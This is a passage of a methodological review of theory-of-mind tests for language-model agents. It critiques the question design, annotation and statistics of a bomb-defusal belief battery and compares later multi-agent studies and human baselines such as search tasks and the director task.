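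| Defused phase | "a bomb phase has just been defused?" | "a bomb phase has just been defused?" | "you know a bomb phase has just been defused?" |
| Bomb sequence | "the sequence of bomb B?" | "the sequence of bomb B?" | "you know the sequence of bomb B?" |

The wording differs between levels, which could affect the answers. Only the second-order questions begin with an instruction to answer from "the observation and previous history", a reminder that might have helped at the other levels too. The question about a changed bomb is labelled second-order, but it concerns whether Charlie is aware of something Alpha did. Developmental psychologists would class it as first-order because it involves only one mental state, Charlie's.

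Two of the introspection questions reveal the fact they are about. An agent that did not know someone had defused a phase will learn it from reading "Do you know a bomb phase has just been defused?", so it is hard to see when it should answer no. The questions about room contents and bomb sequences do not have this problem, because they do not reveal the contents or the sequence.

A more basic limitation is that all twelve questions are about whether somebody knows something, and none is about what that person believes instead. Li and colleagues write that the teammate might hold a false belief, but an agent can correctly answer "no" just by recognising that the teammate lacks the information.

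The game could include a question closer to the Sally–Anne test. Suppose Charlie inspects Bomb 3, learns that its sequence is red then green, and leaves. Alpha then comes in and cuts the red phase without telling anyone. The experimenters could ask Alpha which colour Charlie thinks comes next. The right answer is red, although the bomb now needs green. An agent that reports the bomb's real state would say green, and one that has worked out only that Charlie is missing some information would have no particular reason to say red.

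### Alpha finds Bomb 3 in Room 5

The paper's main example is about room contents. Alpha enters Room 5 and sees that Bomb 3 is there. If the experimenters ask Alpha whether it knows the current contents of Room 5, the correct answer is yes, wherever Charlie is. If they ask whether it knows the bomb's sequence, the correct answer is no unless Alpha had already learned it elsewhere, because seeing a bomb does not reveal its colours.

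The answers about Charlie depend on what Charlie has seen and heard:

| Charlie's situation | Does Charlie know the contents of Room 5? | Is Charlie aware that Alpha knows them? |
|---|---|---|
| In Room 5 with Alpha | Yes | Yes |
| Left Room 5 earlier and has had no message | No, if "current" is strict | Yes, if Charlie reasons from Alpha's location |
| Elsewhere, but has read Alpha's announcement | Yes | Yes |

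If Charlie is in Room 5, both agents see the bomb and each other, so both answers are yes.

If Charlie left the room earlier, it knows what the room contained at that time. The rules provide no way to move a bomb, so this information stays accurate until somebody defuses one there. Until then, one could reasonably say that Charlie knows what is in the room. In the paper's example, Charlie had moved from Room 5 to Room 6, and the agent replied that Charlie did not know the current contents of Room 5 and had only the information from before it left. Li and colleagues counted this as correct, so they evidently took "current" strictly.

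The second-order answer in this case is less clear. Charlie has heard nothing from Alpha, which suggests a no. But Charlie's next observation will place Alpha in Room 5, and Charlie knows that anyone in a room can see its contents, which suggests a yes. An agent moves at most one room per round, and its teammates read its location every round, so they can notice every room it visits. An ideal reasoner in Charlie's position would therefore always realise that Alpha had seen the room. If the annotators reasoned this way, an agent could get this question right by answering yes whenever it had been in the room.

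The third case can arise only later, because an agent writes its message together with its action, before it sees the result. Alpha can say that it is going into Room 5, but it can announce the bomb only on its next turn at the earliest. Charlie then has to receive another observation before it can read the announcement. From then on both answers are yes, because Charlie knows about the bomb and knows that Alpha does too.

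An answer that Li and colleagues counted as correct shows how much this timing matters. Asked whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 5, the agent said yes, because Alpha had earlier announced that it was moving there to help with Bomb 3. That message stated a plan, so Charlie had to assume that Alpha had carried it out, or check the list of locations. The message also revealed that Bomb 3 was in Room 5. The paper's account implies that the other answer, which said that Charlie did not know the room's contents, concerned the same moment. If so, the annotators accepted a message as grounds for a yes to the second-order question but still counted no as the correct answer to the first-order one.

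Questions about bomb sequences separate the two levels better, because neither a location nor the score reveals what an inspection found. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the game, and in one sample message Alpha tells the team that it is inspecting Bomb 1 in Room 0. If Charlie reads this while elsewhere, Charlie can tell that Alpha will have the sequence, but Charlie does not have it, so the first-order answer is no and the second-order answer is yes. If Alpha had inspected the bomb without sending a message, both answers would be no, and if it had then sent the sequence to the team, both would be yes. An agent that always gives the same answer at both levels will get the first case wrong.

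Even here an annotator has to check the record closely, because an agent can learn a bomb's sequence without inspecting the bomb. If the agent tries the wrong cutter, the error message includes the sequence.

### How the annotators decided what was correct

The agents answered in ordinary sentences, and human annotators judged whether each answer was right. The annotators could see everything that all three agents had done and written. Li and colleagues call them hired annotators in the main text but experimenters in the caption to the results. The annotators discussed difficult cases to keep their standard consistent, but the paper does not report how often two annotators agreed before discussion.

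The annotators considered whether the teammate was in the room and observed the consequence, whether it had been in the room before, and whether anyone had told it about the consequence. The paper does not explain what they did when these criteria conflicted.

Presence and communication together are close to the access rule. An earlier visit differs because it gives access only to the room as it was then. In the red-green bomb example, Charlie saw the bomb and left, and Alpha then cut the red phase. Charlie has not returned or been told about the change. Its visit is a good reason to say that Charlie knows there is a bomb in Room 5, but no reason to say that it knows the bomb's state has changed.

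Because Charlie has been in Room 5, it has a false belief about the next colour rather than no belief, and it may walk back with its red cutter to do a job that Alpha has already done. The difference between false belief and ignorance matters to the team, but the right answer to "Does player Charlie know…" is no in both cases.

According to the prompt, teammates cannot know the result of an action unless somebody tells them. This implies that if Alpha inspects a bomb while Charlie is in the same room, Charlie does not learn the sequence. The annotators' criterion allows for this by requiring the teammate to observe the consequence as well as be present, so the annotators would have to check what Charlie's own observation contained.

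The answer to a second-order question depends on whether Charlie could have learned that Alpha knows, for example by being there when Alpha looked or by hearing that Alpha had looked. Li and colleagues do not spell out this adjustment to the criteria, and they describe higher-order questions that involve communication as "naturally ambiguous".

### When an agent announces something that did not happen

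Between 14% and 38% of the agents' outputs, depending on the type of team, were not valid actions. An agent that attempts an impossible move may already have told its teammates that it is on its way. In one exchange from the 2024 version, Alpha announces that it is moving from Room 3 to Room 5 to help Charlie with Bomb 3. The two rooms are not adjacent, so Alpha stays in Room 3, but Charlie has been told to expect help.

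Li and colleagues found that such cases produced the hardest questions. In their example, Alpha tells the team that it is moving to Room 8, which it cannot reach, and the experimenters then ask whether Charlie is aware that Alpha knows what is in Room 8. The annotators' model answer has three steps:

1. Alpha does not know what is in Room 8, because it never got there.
2. Charlie might assume that Alpha does know, because Alpha said it was going.
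3. But Charlie can see Alpha's location, so it should be able to work out that Alpha never arrived and does not know.

The GPT-4 agent with a belief state replied that Charlie was not explicitly aware that Alpha knew the contents, but might assume that Alpha would eventually learn them. The agent accounted for the effect of the message but missed the first step in the reasoning, that Alpha had not reached the room. The question makes this mistake easy because the phrase "the fact that you know" presupposes knowledge Alpha does not have. A bare "no" would also have been defensible, but an agent that had followed none of the reasoning could have given the same answer. Annotators can read the full answer to see how much of the reasoning the agent followed.

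This is the closest the published examples come to a real false-belief test, since Charlie may wrongly think that Alpha has seen Room 8. Whether Charlie thinks so depends on how carefully it has read the list of locations, which the annotators could not observe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key is based on the assumption that each agent handles information as a rational person would. The annotators also counted the location list as evidence in at least one case, although it is not among their three criteria.

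### Comparing belief states instead

Li and colleagues suggest a way to avoid relying on annotators. Each agent already keeps a written summary of what it believes about the game, and this summary could serve as the answer key for questions about that agent. They also propose extending the summary to cover what teammates know. One could then compare Alpha's entry about Charlie with Charlie's own summary, without asking any questions.

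In the case of the red-green bomb, Charlie's summary should still give the remaining sequence as red then green. Alpha's entry about Charlie could take several forms:

| Alpha's entry for what Charlie believes about Bomb 3 | What it suggests about Alpha |
|---|---|
| Red then green | It has attributed the right false belief |
| Green | It has given Charlie its own, newer information |
| Unknown | It has attributed ignorance, or forgotten Charlie's visit |

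This is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. The method could also test second-order beliefs by having Alpha record what it thinks Charlie believes about Alpha's knowledge, then comparing that with Charlie's entry about Alpha.

The main drawback is that Charlie's summary may be inaccurate. If Alpha announces that it has cut the red phase and Charlie reads the message but fails to update its summary, Alpha will lose credit for reasonably assuming that Charlie now knows. Alpha could also gain undeserved credit by making the same mistake as Charlie, since all three agents run on the same model. Charlie also may not act on what it has written. It would be safer to score Alpha twice, once against Charlie's summary and once against a record of what Charlie had seen and read. Cases where the two scores differ would point to a problem with Charlie's summary.

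When Li and colleagues reused the game in 2024, they kept the belief-state agents, moved to a newer GPT-4 model and raised the limit to 100 rounds. By then they were using it to collect example messages for training other agents, and they reported no belief questions or comparisons between belief states.

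## The battery's scores and what they support

Li and colleagues published the battery's results in December 2023 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The scores are now old and provide little evidence about current models.

| What the questions were about | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own knowledge (introspection) | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
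| A teammate's knowledge (first-order) | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| A teammate's awareness of the agent's knowledge (second-order) | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT at every level and that the explicit belief state improved GPT-4 further, though they considered the models' theory of mind limited. GPT-4 leads ChatGPT by only one point at introspection, which is no evidence of a difference, and the larger gaps need closer examination.

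### How well the teams played

| Team | Mean score (maximum 90) | Mean rounds (limit 30) | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Trained team (MAPPO) | 90 | 11.0 | not reported |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | not reported |
| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | not reported |

MAPPO is a reinforcement-learning method, so its agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Li and colleagues trained them for 45 million time steps, with small extra rewards for using the right cutter. The planner directs all three agents centrally and shares all information between them. It can also sort the bombs by distance from the start, which requires knowing where they are. Its 6.0 rounds are therefore a lower bound that a team searching unknown rooms could hardly reach.

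The paper's best-supported result is that the belief state made games shorter. It cut the average game from 28.3 rounds to 12.3, while games of the same kind typically differed by only two or three rounds. With the belief state, GPT-4 came close to the trained team without any training on the game.

ChatGPT's performance is less impressive than Li and colleagues suggest in writing that all the language-model teams beat random play. Its average was only about five points above the random team's, whose scores had a standard deviation of 14.7. Scores come in tens, so ChatGPT's reported mean and spread are possible only if its three games ended at 40, 40 and 50, results that a random team would often match.

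### How much of the gain could be chance

Whether the belief state improved GPT-4's answers depends on how many questions the agents answered, which Li and colleagues do not report. A reader can still work out what a plausible number would imply. For two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each based on *n* independent questions, the standard error of the difference is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

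This is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, and researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. With 100 questions per team at each level, the belief state's gains look like this:

| Level | Gain in accuracy | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 17.2 points | 4.3 points | 4.0 |
| First-order | 20.1 points | 6.3 points | 3.2 |
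| Second-order | 5.1 points | 6.6 points | 0.8 |

The second-order gain is smaller than its standard error. Each team would need to answer about 680 questions for a gain of that size to reach two standard errors, and the games were almost certainly too short for that. Li and colleagues asked a question after each action, and the belief-state team's three agents had about 111 turns in total across three games that averaged 12.3 rounds.

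If the experimenters divided those turns evenly among the levels, each level had about 37 questions. Two of the team's three scores fit a total of 36: 35 right answers make 97.2%, and 25 make 69.4%. The first-order score of 80.1% does not fit, because 29 out of 36 is 80.6%, and no number of right answers out of fewer than 136 rounds to 80.1%. Perhaps the experimenters asked about both teammates on some turns or averaged the percentages from the three games, or perhaps the figure is a typo. If each level did have about 36 questions, and the GPT-4 team without a belief state was questioned at each level on a third of its roughly 255 turns, the first-order gain would shrink to about 2.4 standard errors.

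The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which is optimistic. Losing track of where Charlie has been may make an agent get several questions wrong, and all the answers for each kind of team come from three games. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same game would make the standard errors about 1.6 times as large, assuming 33 questions per game. The first-order gain would then be about two standard errors instead of three. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a 20-point difference suggests.

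### Each team sat its own test

The questions were about what the agents had just done, so teams that played differently answered different questions. This matters most when comparing GPT-4 with and without a belief state. The team without one played more than twice as long and made invalid moves twice as often. Multiplying turns by the share of invalid actions gives roughly 72 invalid actions over its three games, compared with about 15 for the belief-state team.

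Failed actions produced some of the hardest questions, and longer games offer more chances to ask about events no longer in the agent's two-round memory. Some of the belief state's gain may therefore come from an easier test. A fairer comparison would record one set of games and ask both versions of the agent the same questions at fixed points in those games.

### Why 11.6% is too low for guessing

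ChatGPT's second-order score of 11.6% is the strangest in the table because it is far below chance. Every question in the battery invites a yes or a no, so guessing at random would average about 50%, whatever the right answers were, and would almost never score below 35% over 100 questions. If only the yes or no counted, reversing all of ChatGPT's answers would have given a score of 88.4%, well above the best team's.

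ChatGPT probably gave the same answer nearly every time, and that answer was usually wrong. Suppose that the right answer is yes for a share *q* of the questions, and that an agent says yes to a share *a* of them without regard to the truth. Its expected accuracy is

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

This can't be lower than the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Ignoring sampling error, a score of 11.6% therefore means that one of the two answers was right at least 88% of the time, unless ChatGPT's answers were somehow negatively correlated with the correct ones.

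The correct answer was probably yes more often than no. In the example that Li and colleagues print, Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 5, and ChatGPT got this wrong. A teammate can also often work out what an agent has seen from the list of locations. But one example is weak evidence, and the annotators may have rejected some answers for bad reasoning even when the yes or no was right.

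GPT-4's second-order scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. If yes was also the right answer to 88% of the second-order questions, an agent that always said yes would have beaten the belief-state team's 69.4% by almost 20 points. If the right answers were evenly split between yes and no, 69.4% would be clearly better than any fixed answer. The balance of yes and no answers could also explain why GPT-4 without a belief state scored slightly higher on second-order questions than on first-order ones, even though children find second-order stories harder. But that gap is only 4.3 points, less than its standard error with 100 questions.

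On the introspection questions, the right answer was probably yes in most cases, because the experimenters asked about the result of something the agent had just done. An agent that couldn't tell what it knew from what it didn't could therefore score well by always claiming to know. Li and colleagues could have avoided this problem by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was yes and questions whose right answer was no, then averaging the two. An agent that always gave the same answer would then have scored 50%.

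### Ignorance, and one real false belief

Even a balanced set of these questions would mostly have tested ignorance attribution, for which the access rule is usually enough. A short program that applied the annotators' criteria to the full game record would probably answer nearly every first-order question correctly. The belief-state team scored lower, at 80.1%, so its errors may have come from an incomplete record of who was where rather than from difficulty with the idea of belief.

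The Room 8 case is different because Alpha announced a move it could not make, which may have given Charlie a false belief. The access rule gives poor guidance here because what Charlie heard was untrue. If Charlie believed the announcement, it now credits Alpha with knowledge that Alpha lacks. Charlie might then skip Room 8, thinking Alpha has searched it, and the team could lose time.

The last step of the annotators' model answer is false if the game used the map printed in the prompt. The answer starts with Alpha's failure to reach Room 8, but concludes that Charlie should realise Alpha could not move to Room 5 and does not know what is in it. On that map, Room 5 is the only room without a hallway to Room 8, so Alpha was in Room 5 when the move failed and could see everything there.

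This is probably a clerical error, and the intended answer is clear. But the annotators had the complete record and still mixed up where Alpha was with where it was going. Similar errors elsewhere in the answer key would have affected the scores. If the key were wrong on one question in ten, an agent that answered everything correctly would score 90%.

Li and colleagues report no separate score for cases like this one, so a model could fail all of them and still have a high average. False beliefs were also harder in a newer paper, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, where every model, like the human participants, was better at getting someone to hold a true belief than a false one.

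### Better memory or better mindreading

The explicit belief state may have raised the scores by helping GPT-4 remember the game or by helping it reason about its teammates. The format makes the memory explanation more likely, since nothing in it records what a teammate knows.

The pattern of gains also favours memory. It is easiest to see in the share of errors that disappeared:

| Level | Errors without belief state | Errors with belief state | Share of errors removed |
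|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 20.0% | 2.8% | 86% |
| First-order | 40.0% | 19.9% | 50% |
| Second-order | 35.7% | 30.6% | 14% |

The summary eliminated nearly all the introspection errors, since an agent can often read those answers off its own summary. It eliminated half the first-order errors and barely helped with second-order questions, where the agent must work out what the teammate could infer about it. A memory aid would be expected to produce this pattern, although differences between the teams' questions may also have contributed.

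The improvement in play has a similar explanation. The share of invalid actions fell by half, which Li and colleagues attribute to the summary repeating rules from much earlier in the prompt. A team can finish much sooner by taking fewer invalid actions, even if its members understand one another no better.

An experiment would help separate the two explanations by giving one version of the agent the complete game history and another the same history plus a summary. If the history alone produced the same gain, the belief state would have been compensating for the two-round limit. Current models can easily read the full history of a game this short.

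### Later attempts to add beliefs to agents

Researchers have since tested belief components in other team tasks, with mixed results. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kostka and Chudziak had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to city districts whose health declines when supplies run low. One component made each agent write down what it expected its teammates to do. The other made each agent write down its own view of the situation. A logic program then checked this view for contradictions and gave the agent up to three attempts to fix them. Each model played with neither component, one of them, and both.

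The components did not reliably improve coordination. GPT-4o did well in all four set-ups, and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both components. The small model Llama 3.1 8B did best with the teammate component alone and got worse when the other was added. Kostka and Chudziak found that weaker models often predicted their teammates' behaviour wrongly and coordinated badly as a result. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because they ran no significance tests and say only that each set-up had multiple trials. The five models were also old by 2026, and none was newer than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation.

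A much larger experiment separates the effect of sharing information from that of reasoning about a partner. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 1,000 household tasks in a simulated home. In each task, one agent played a human and the other a robot, and they could not message each other. In some runs, the agents pooled what they knew about objects whenever they were in the same room. In others, they could see what their partner was doing when they were in the same room. The experiment also varied whether an agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

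Pooling knowledge about objects is the change most like a memory aid. By itself, it shortened the tasks by 25% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 23% for DeepSeek V3.2 and barely changed their success rates. However, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3%. The researchers suspect that this model failed to identify which changes in its list of objects its partner had caused.

Requiring a prediction lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 7.1 points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. With one run per combination, the smallest drops could be due to chance, but so many drops in the same direction would be very unlikely if prediction had no effect. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents committed too early to what they expected, and sometimes left a job undone because they assumed the partner would do it. Another possible cause is the limit of 250 tokens per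 planning step, since a written prediction leaves the agent less space to plan its own move. Predicting an action differs from attributing a belief, so the result bears only indirectly on a belief state like Li and colleagues'.

Some partner models do help. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tracked its teammate's skill and earned more than the other language-model agents in the comparison. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates how many levels of reasoning its partner uses and matches them, which improved coordination in their tests. Both agents model the partner from its past behavior. That may be why they succeed where simply telling an agent to think about its partner does not, though no experiment has directly compared the two approaches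 on the bomb-defusal game.

### A newer test of one's own and a teammate's knowledge

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the battery on newer models. The closest counterpart is *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), in which Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Each model reads about a room where players come and go and move objects between containers. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. It can ask another player, tell another player, or pass, and it loses half a point for asking or telling.

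Ackerman balanced the scenarios so that a model choosing the same action every time would score 50%. In half of the self-knowledge scenarios, the model's character sees the last object go into the container and should pass. In the other half, the character leaves while others stay, so the contents may have changed and it should ask its teammate. Ten human participants did well on all the tasks.

Ackerman also put questions about the same scenarios to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had to answer in a single word without writing out any reasoning. This is the part most like the battery, and the order of difficulty is reversed:

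| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Does the teammate know what is in the container? | 95.0% |
| What does the mistaken teammate think is in it? | 99.7% |
| Does the model's own character know? | 61.5% |

In Ackerman's scenarios, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 52.5% on the question about their own knowledge, close to chance. Recent models do much better when they can reason in writing first, and some then match people on the self-knowledge task. In the battery, by contrast, introspection was the easiest level, and the best team scored 97.2%. The results most likely differ because the battery mostly asked agents about things they had just seen or done, whereas Ackerman's scenarios often require a model to notice that something may have happened in its absence. The battery's 2023 introspection scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can tell when its own information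 is out of date.

Ackerman also tested a much fuller version of the belief-state idea. He replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, then had models that couldn't write out their reasoning choose an action. Their average rose from 53.2% to 91.9% on the self-knowledge task, and from 64.3% to 97.4% on telling a teammate's true beliefs from false ones. The models could mostly use the information once they had it, so their main difficulty was working it out from the events. But Ackerman had already worked it out for them when he wrote the list. Li and colleagues' agents had to write their own summaries, so adding a line for Charlie's beliefs would help only if Alpha could fill it in correctly.

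An agent may also fail to use a correct list. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini received explicit descriptions of the characters' first- and second-order beliefs but failed to use them to interpret what a speaker meant. It did no better with first-order beliefs than with second-order ones. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model and the task was different, but the result shows why a separate test has to check whether an agent uses a belief that is already in its prompt.

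## People and language models following beliefs in search teams

The best team in the battery answered 80.1% of the first-order questions and 69.4% of the second-order questions correctly. Those scores are hard to judge because nobody put the questions to human players. Two studies of similar search tasks suggest how people might do. In both, people made many mistakes, some because the answer key was based on information they didn't have.

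### Predicting what a searcher will do

In about 2021, Li and colleagues, some of whom later worked on the battery, looked for a human baseline. They had eight people search a damaged office building in the video game Minecraft. Each searcher had 15 minutes to find and treat 20 victims, five of whom would die after seven minutes. The map showed the building before the damage, so searchers ran into blocked routes and new openings. As a searcher approached the entrance to a room, a device signalled whether there were victims inside, but only some searchers knew what the signals meant.

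The searchers thought aloud as they played, and their remarks showed what they believed more directly than their movements did. But the remarks were too incomplete to serve as a full answer key, and they were hard to classify. When two raters sorted the remarks from one mission into 27 categories, they agreed 64.4% of the time.

The researchers then recruited 50 people online as observers. Each watched a recording of one mission, with a map of the searcher's position but without the spoken thoughts. The video stopped just before each of 30 decisions, and the observer predicted what the searcher would do. The next clip showed what the searcher did, so observers could learn from their mistakes.

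| What the observer predicted | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Will the searcher enter this door? | 31.2% | 50% |
| Will the searcher treat this victim? | 56.0% | 50% |
| Which location will the searcher go to next? | 58.2% | depends on the options |
| Which of three treatment strategies is the searcher following? | 65.5% | 33% |
| Knowledge condition ("Beep") | 46.2% | 50% |
| Knowledge condition ("Victim") | 74.0% | 50% |

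Li and colleagues conclude that observers were close to guessing on most questions other than the next location. This understates their accuracy on treatment strategy and in the "Victim" condition, where they did much better than chance. On the door question, observers would have scored 68.8% if they had reversed every answer, so they were making a systematic mistake. The question came up whenever a door or hole came into view, and a searcher walking down a corridor passes many doors, so observers may have predicted too often that searchers would go in.

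The researchers' explanation is that observers cannot see what a searcher has forgotten. A searcher may go back into a room because he has forgotten searching it, and observers cannot tell this from the recording until he does it. Observers' accuracy on doors and victims fell slightly during the mission despite the feedback, which is consistent with this explanation. The share of searchers' reports on subjects they could be wrong about, such as where they were or which rooms they had searched, rose from 17.0% in the first half to 34.8% in the second, but the researchers did not check how many of these reports were actually wrong. Forgetting also does not readily explain why observers did worse than chance on doors.

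One searcher had been in every room but could not find the last few victims. "I don't remember if there were any in 207," he said, and went back to check. He knew he had forgotten what was in Room 207, so he did not have a false belief about it. An observer using the access rule would have said he knew what was in the room, because he had seen it.

The same problem could affect the test battery, whose annotators considered whether a teammate had been in a room before. Charlie had only two rounds of history, so it may have lost a bomb's sequence that the game record shows it learned.

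An observer can also predict an action correctly while being wrong about the beliefs behind it because, as Li and colleagues point out, many different sets of beliefs can lead to the same action. Observers who correctly predicted the searcher's next location more often cited his position and how much of the building he had covered, both of which they could see on the map. Those who got it wrong relied more on other considerations, such as what the searcher believed about the victims' locations. Li and colleagues also report that computer agents had predicted treatment strategy with 98.8% accuracy and the next location with 68.5% accuracy in similar tasks, better than the observers.

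### Adults who do not use what they know

The observers lacked information about the searchers' memories, but adults also make mistakes when they have all the information they need. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had participants move objects around a four-by-four grid on instructions from a "director" sitting on the other side. Some squares were covered on the director's side, so only the participant could see what was in them.

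Suppose a cassette tape is in an open square and a roll of sticky tape is in a covered one. The director says to move "the tape". She cannot see the roll, so she must mean the cassette. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that participants in the original experiment tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases. Over four cases, 71% of participants did so at least once and 46% at least twice. Nobody did so when the hidden object didn't fit the instruction.

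Keysar and colleagues argue that adults can work out what another person knows but do not reliably use it to interpret what that person says. Hawkins and Goodman replicated the basic result online, finding errors in 43% of cases, and *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists another successful replication.

It is less clear what the errors mean. Hawkins and Goodman think that participants reasonably expected the director to be precise. A director who knows that some objects are hidden from her would normally be careful to say "cassette", so "the tape" suggests the roll. When Hawkins and Goodman let directors choose their own words, the descriptions were more precise and errors fell to 24% of cases. Most of the remaining errors involved two pairs of objects that were still easy to confuse, such as a round hairbrush and a flat one. Without those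 two pairs, the error rate was 10%. Rubio-Fernández (2017) goes further and disputes that the task reliably tests whether people use theory of mind.

Hawkins and Goodman's explanation is persuasive for much of the effect. Whether or not it is right, adults who would easily pass the Sally–Anne test can respond as if they had ignored what someone else can see, and how often they do this depends on the wording. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence that practice reduces people's bias towards their own view.

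This complicates the battery's answer key, which assumes rational teammates. A human in Charlie's role might not bother to use Alpha's location to work out which room Alpha has seen. Alpha could then correctly predict that Charlie hasn't worked this out and still be marked wrong.

### Three records of the same conversation

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) directly compared people and language models using recordings from CReST, a collection of conversations between pairs of people on a search task. One person, the searcher, walks around a floor of a building looking for coloured boxes. The other, the director, has a map and guides the searcher by voice from elsewhere. The map is deliberately wrong about where some of the blue boxes are, so the director is likely to actually hold false beliefs at the start. Six of the 23 conversations had video, and these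 contain 1,142 utterances.

After each utterance, an annotator recorded any changes in what the searcher and director believed, what each thought the other believed, and what beliefs they shared, as well as their goals and commitments. If an utterance changed nothing, the annotator wrote "no change". There were three kinds of annotator:

- **Language models.** OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and an 8.5-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma worked from the transcript. All three are well behind current models.
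- **People with only the dialogue.** Two students worked separately, then discussed their disagreements until they had one agreed record.
- **People who also saw the video.** Two people saw the view from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen. Their agreed record served as the reference.

A language-model judge then compared each dialogue-only record with the reference, one field at a time. It sorted the mismatches into contradictions, omissions (the record lacks something in the reference), unsupported beliefs (the record includes something the reference neither confirms nor rules out) and false beliefs. Here "false belief" means an annotator's mistake, so correctly recording that the director is wrong about a box does not count as one.

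Adding up the mismatches over all six conversations gives these totals:

| Record | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total | Per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, dialogue only | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 | 1.1 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 | 3.0 |

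On these figures, people did slightly worse than o3-mini and Gemma and much better than Claude. They added far fewer unsupported beliefs than any model but had the most contradictions. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also give each record a score for each conversation, based on its mismatches per utterance, *s*:

*S* = 1 − (*s* − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − *s*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *s*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest rates in the study. o3-mini had the best score in three conversations, the human pair in two and Gemma in one. A perfect score means only that the rate was the lowest in the study, and o3-mini scored 1.000 on the second conversation despite 120 mismatches in 147 utterances.

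### How far to trust the judge

The comparison between people and models depends heavily on the judge, and the groups did not have the same one. Each model judged its own record, while Claude judged the human one. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' decisions by hand for the first conversation:

| Record | Judge | Mismatches flagged | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, dialogue only | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 (52%) |
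| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 (73%) |

Before the check, people looked no better than o3-mini or Gemma on this conversation. Counting only the mismatches that the check confirmed, people did clearly better than both. If the judges were right equally often in the other five conversations, the human total would fall to about 830, compared with about 1,000 for Gemma, 1,080 for o3-mini and 2,460 for Claude. That would reverse the ranking, though it rests on a large assumption. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that using Claude may have inflated the human counts, and recommend a single separate judge for all groups.

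The check also covers only mismatches that a judge reported, so it cannot show how many a judge missed. Gemma's single reported omission in 1,142 utterances could mean that it rarely left anything out or that it rarely detected its own omissions.

Some of the categories also overlap. The paper defines a contradiction as the searcher and director holding opposing beliefs. Under that definition, an annotator would be penalised for correctly recording the director's mistake about a blue box. The judge's instructions instead define a contradiction as a conflict between the two records, which makes more sense but is hard to tell apart from a false belief. This overlap may be why the judges reported so few false beliefs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest another reason, that an annotator who writes "no change" has made no claim that could be wrong.

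Unsupported beliefs are not always errors either. In one of the paper's examples, someone says "yes", and Gemma records a belief that the searcher knows where a platform and a cubicle are. The judge counted this as a mismatch because the reference has no such belief. But Gemma seems to have followed a worked example in the models' instructions. In that example, the searcher answers "yes" to a question about a filing cabinet, and the sample answer is that the director now believes the searcher believes the cabinet is there. Some of Claude's 1,510 unsupported beliefs may also be sensible inferences that the reference left out, although Kowalyshyn and Scheutz think Claude added most of the excess without evidence.

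Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that the models produce consistent-looking records but fail to tie them to the physical setting. The study partly supports this, but no model saw the video, so we can't tell whether a model with the same view as the reference annotators would make the same mistakes. They also do not report results separately for first-order and second-order beliefs, so it is unclear whether either people or models found second-order beliefs harder.

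### Scoring against what a participant could know

A dialogue-only record can differ from the reference because the annotator reasoned badly or because the dialogue never included the information. If the searcher silently walks into another room, the reference annotators see it on the video. The director, who only hears the searcher's voice, and anyone reading the transcript will have the searcher's location wrong until the searcher mentions it, however well they reason.

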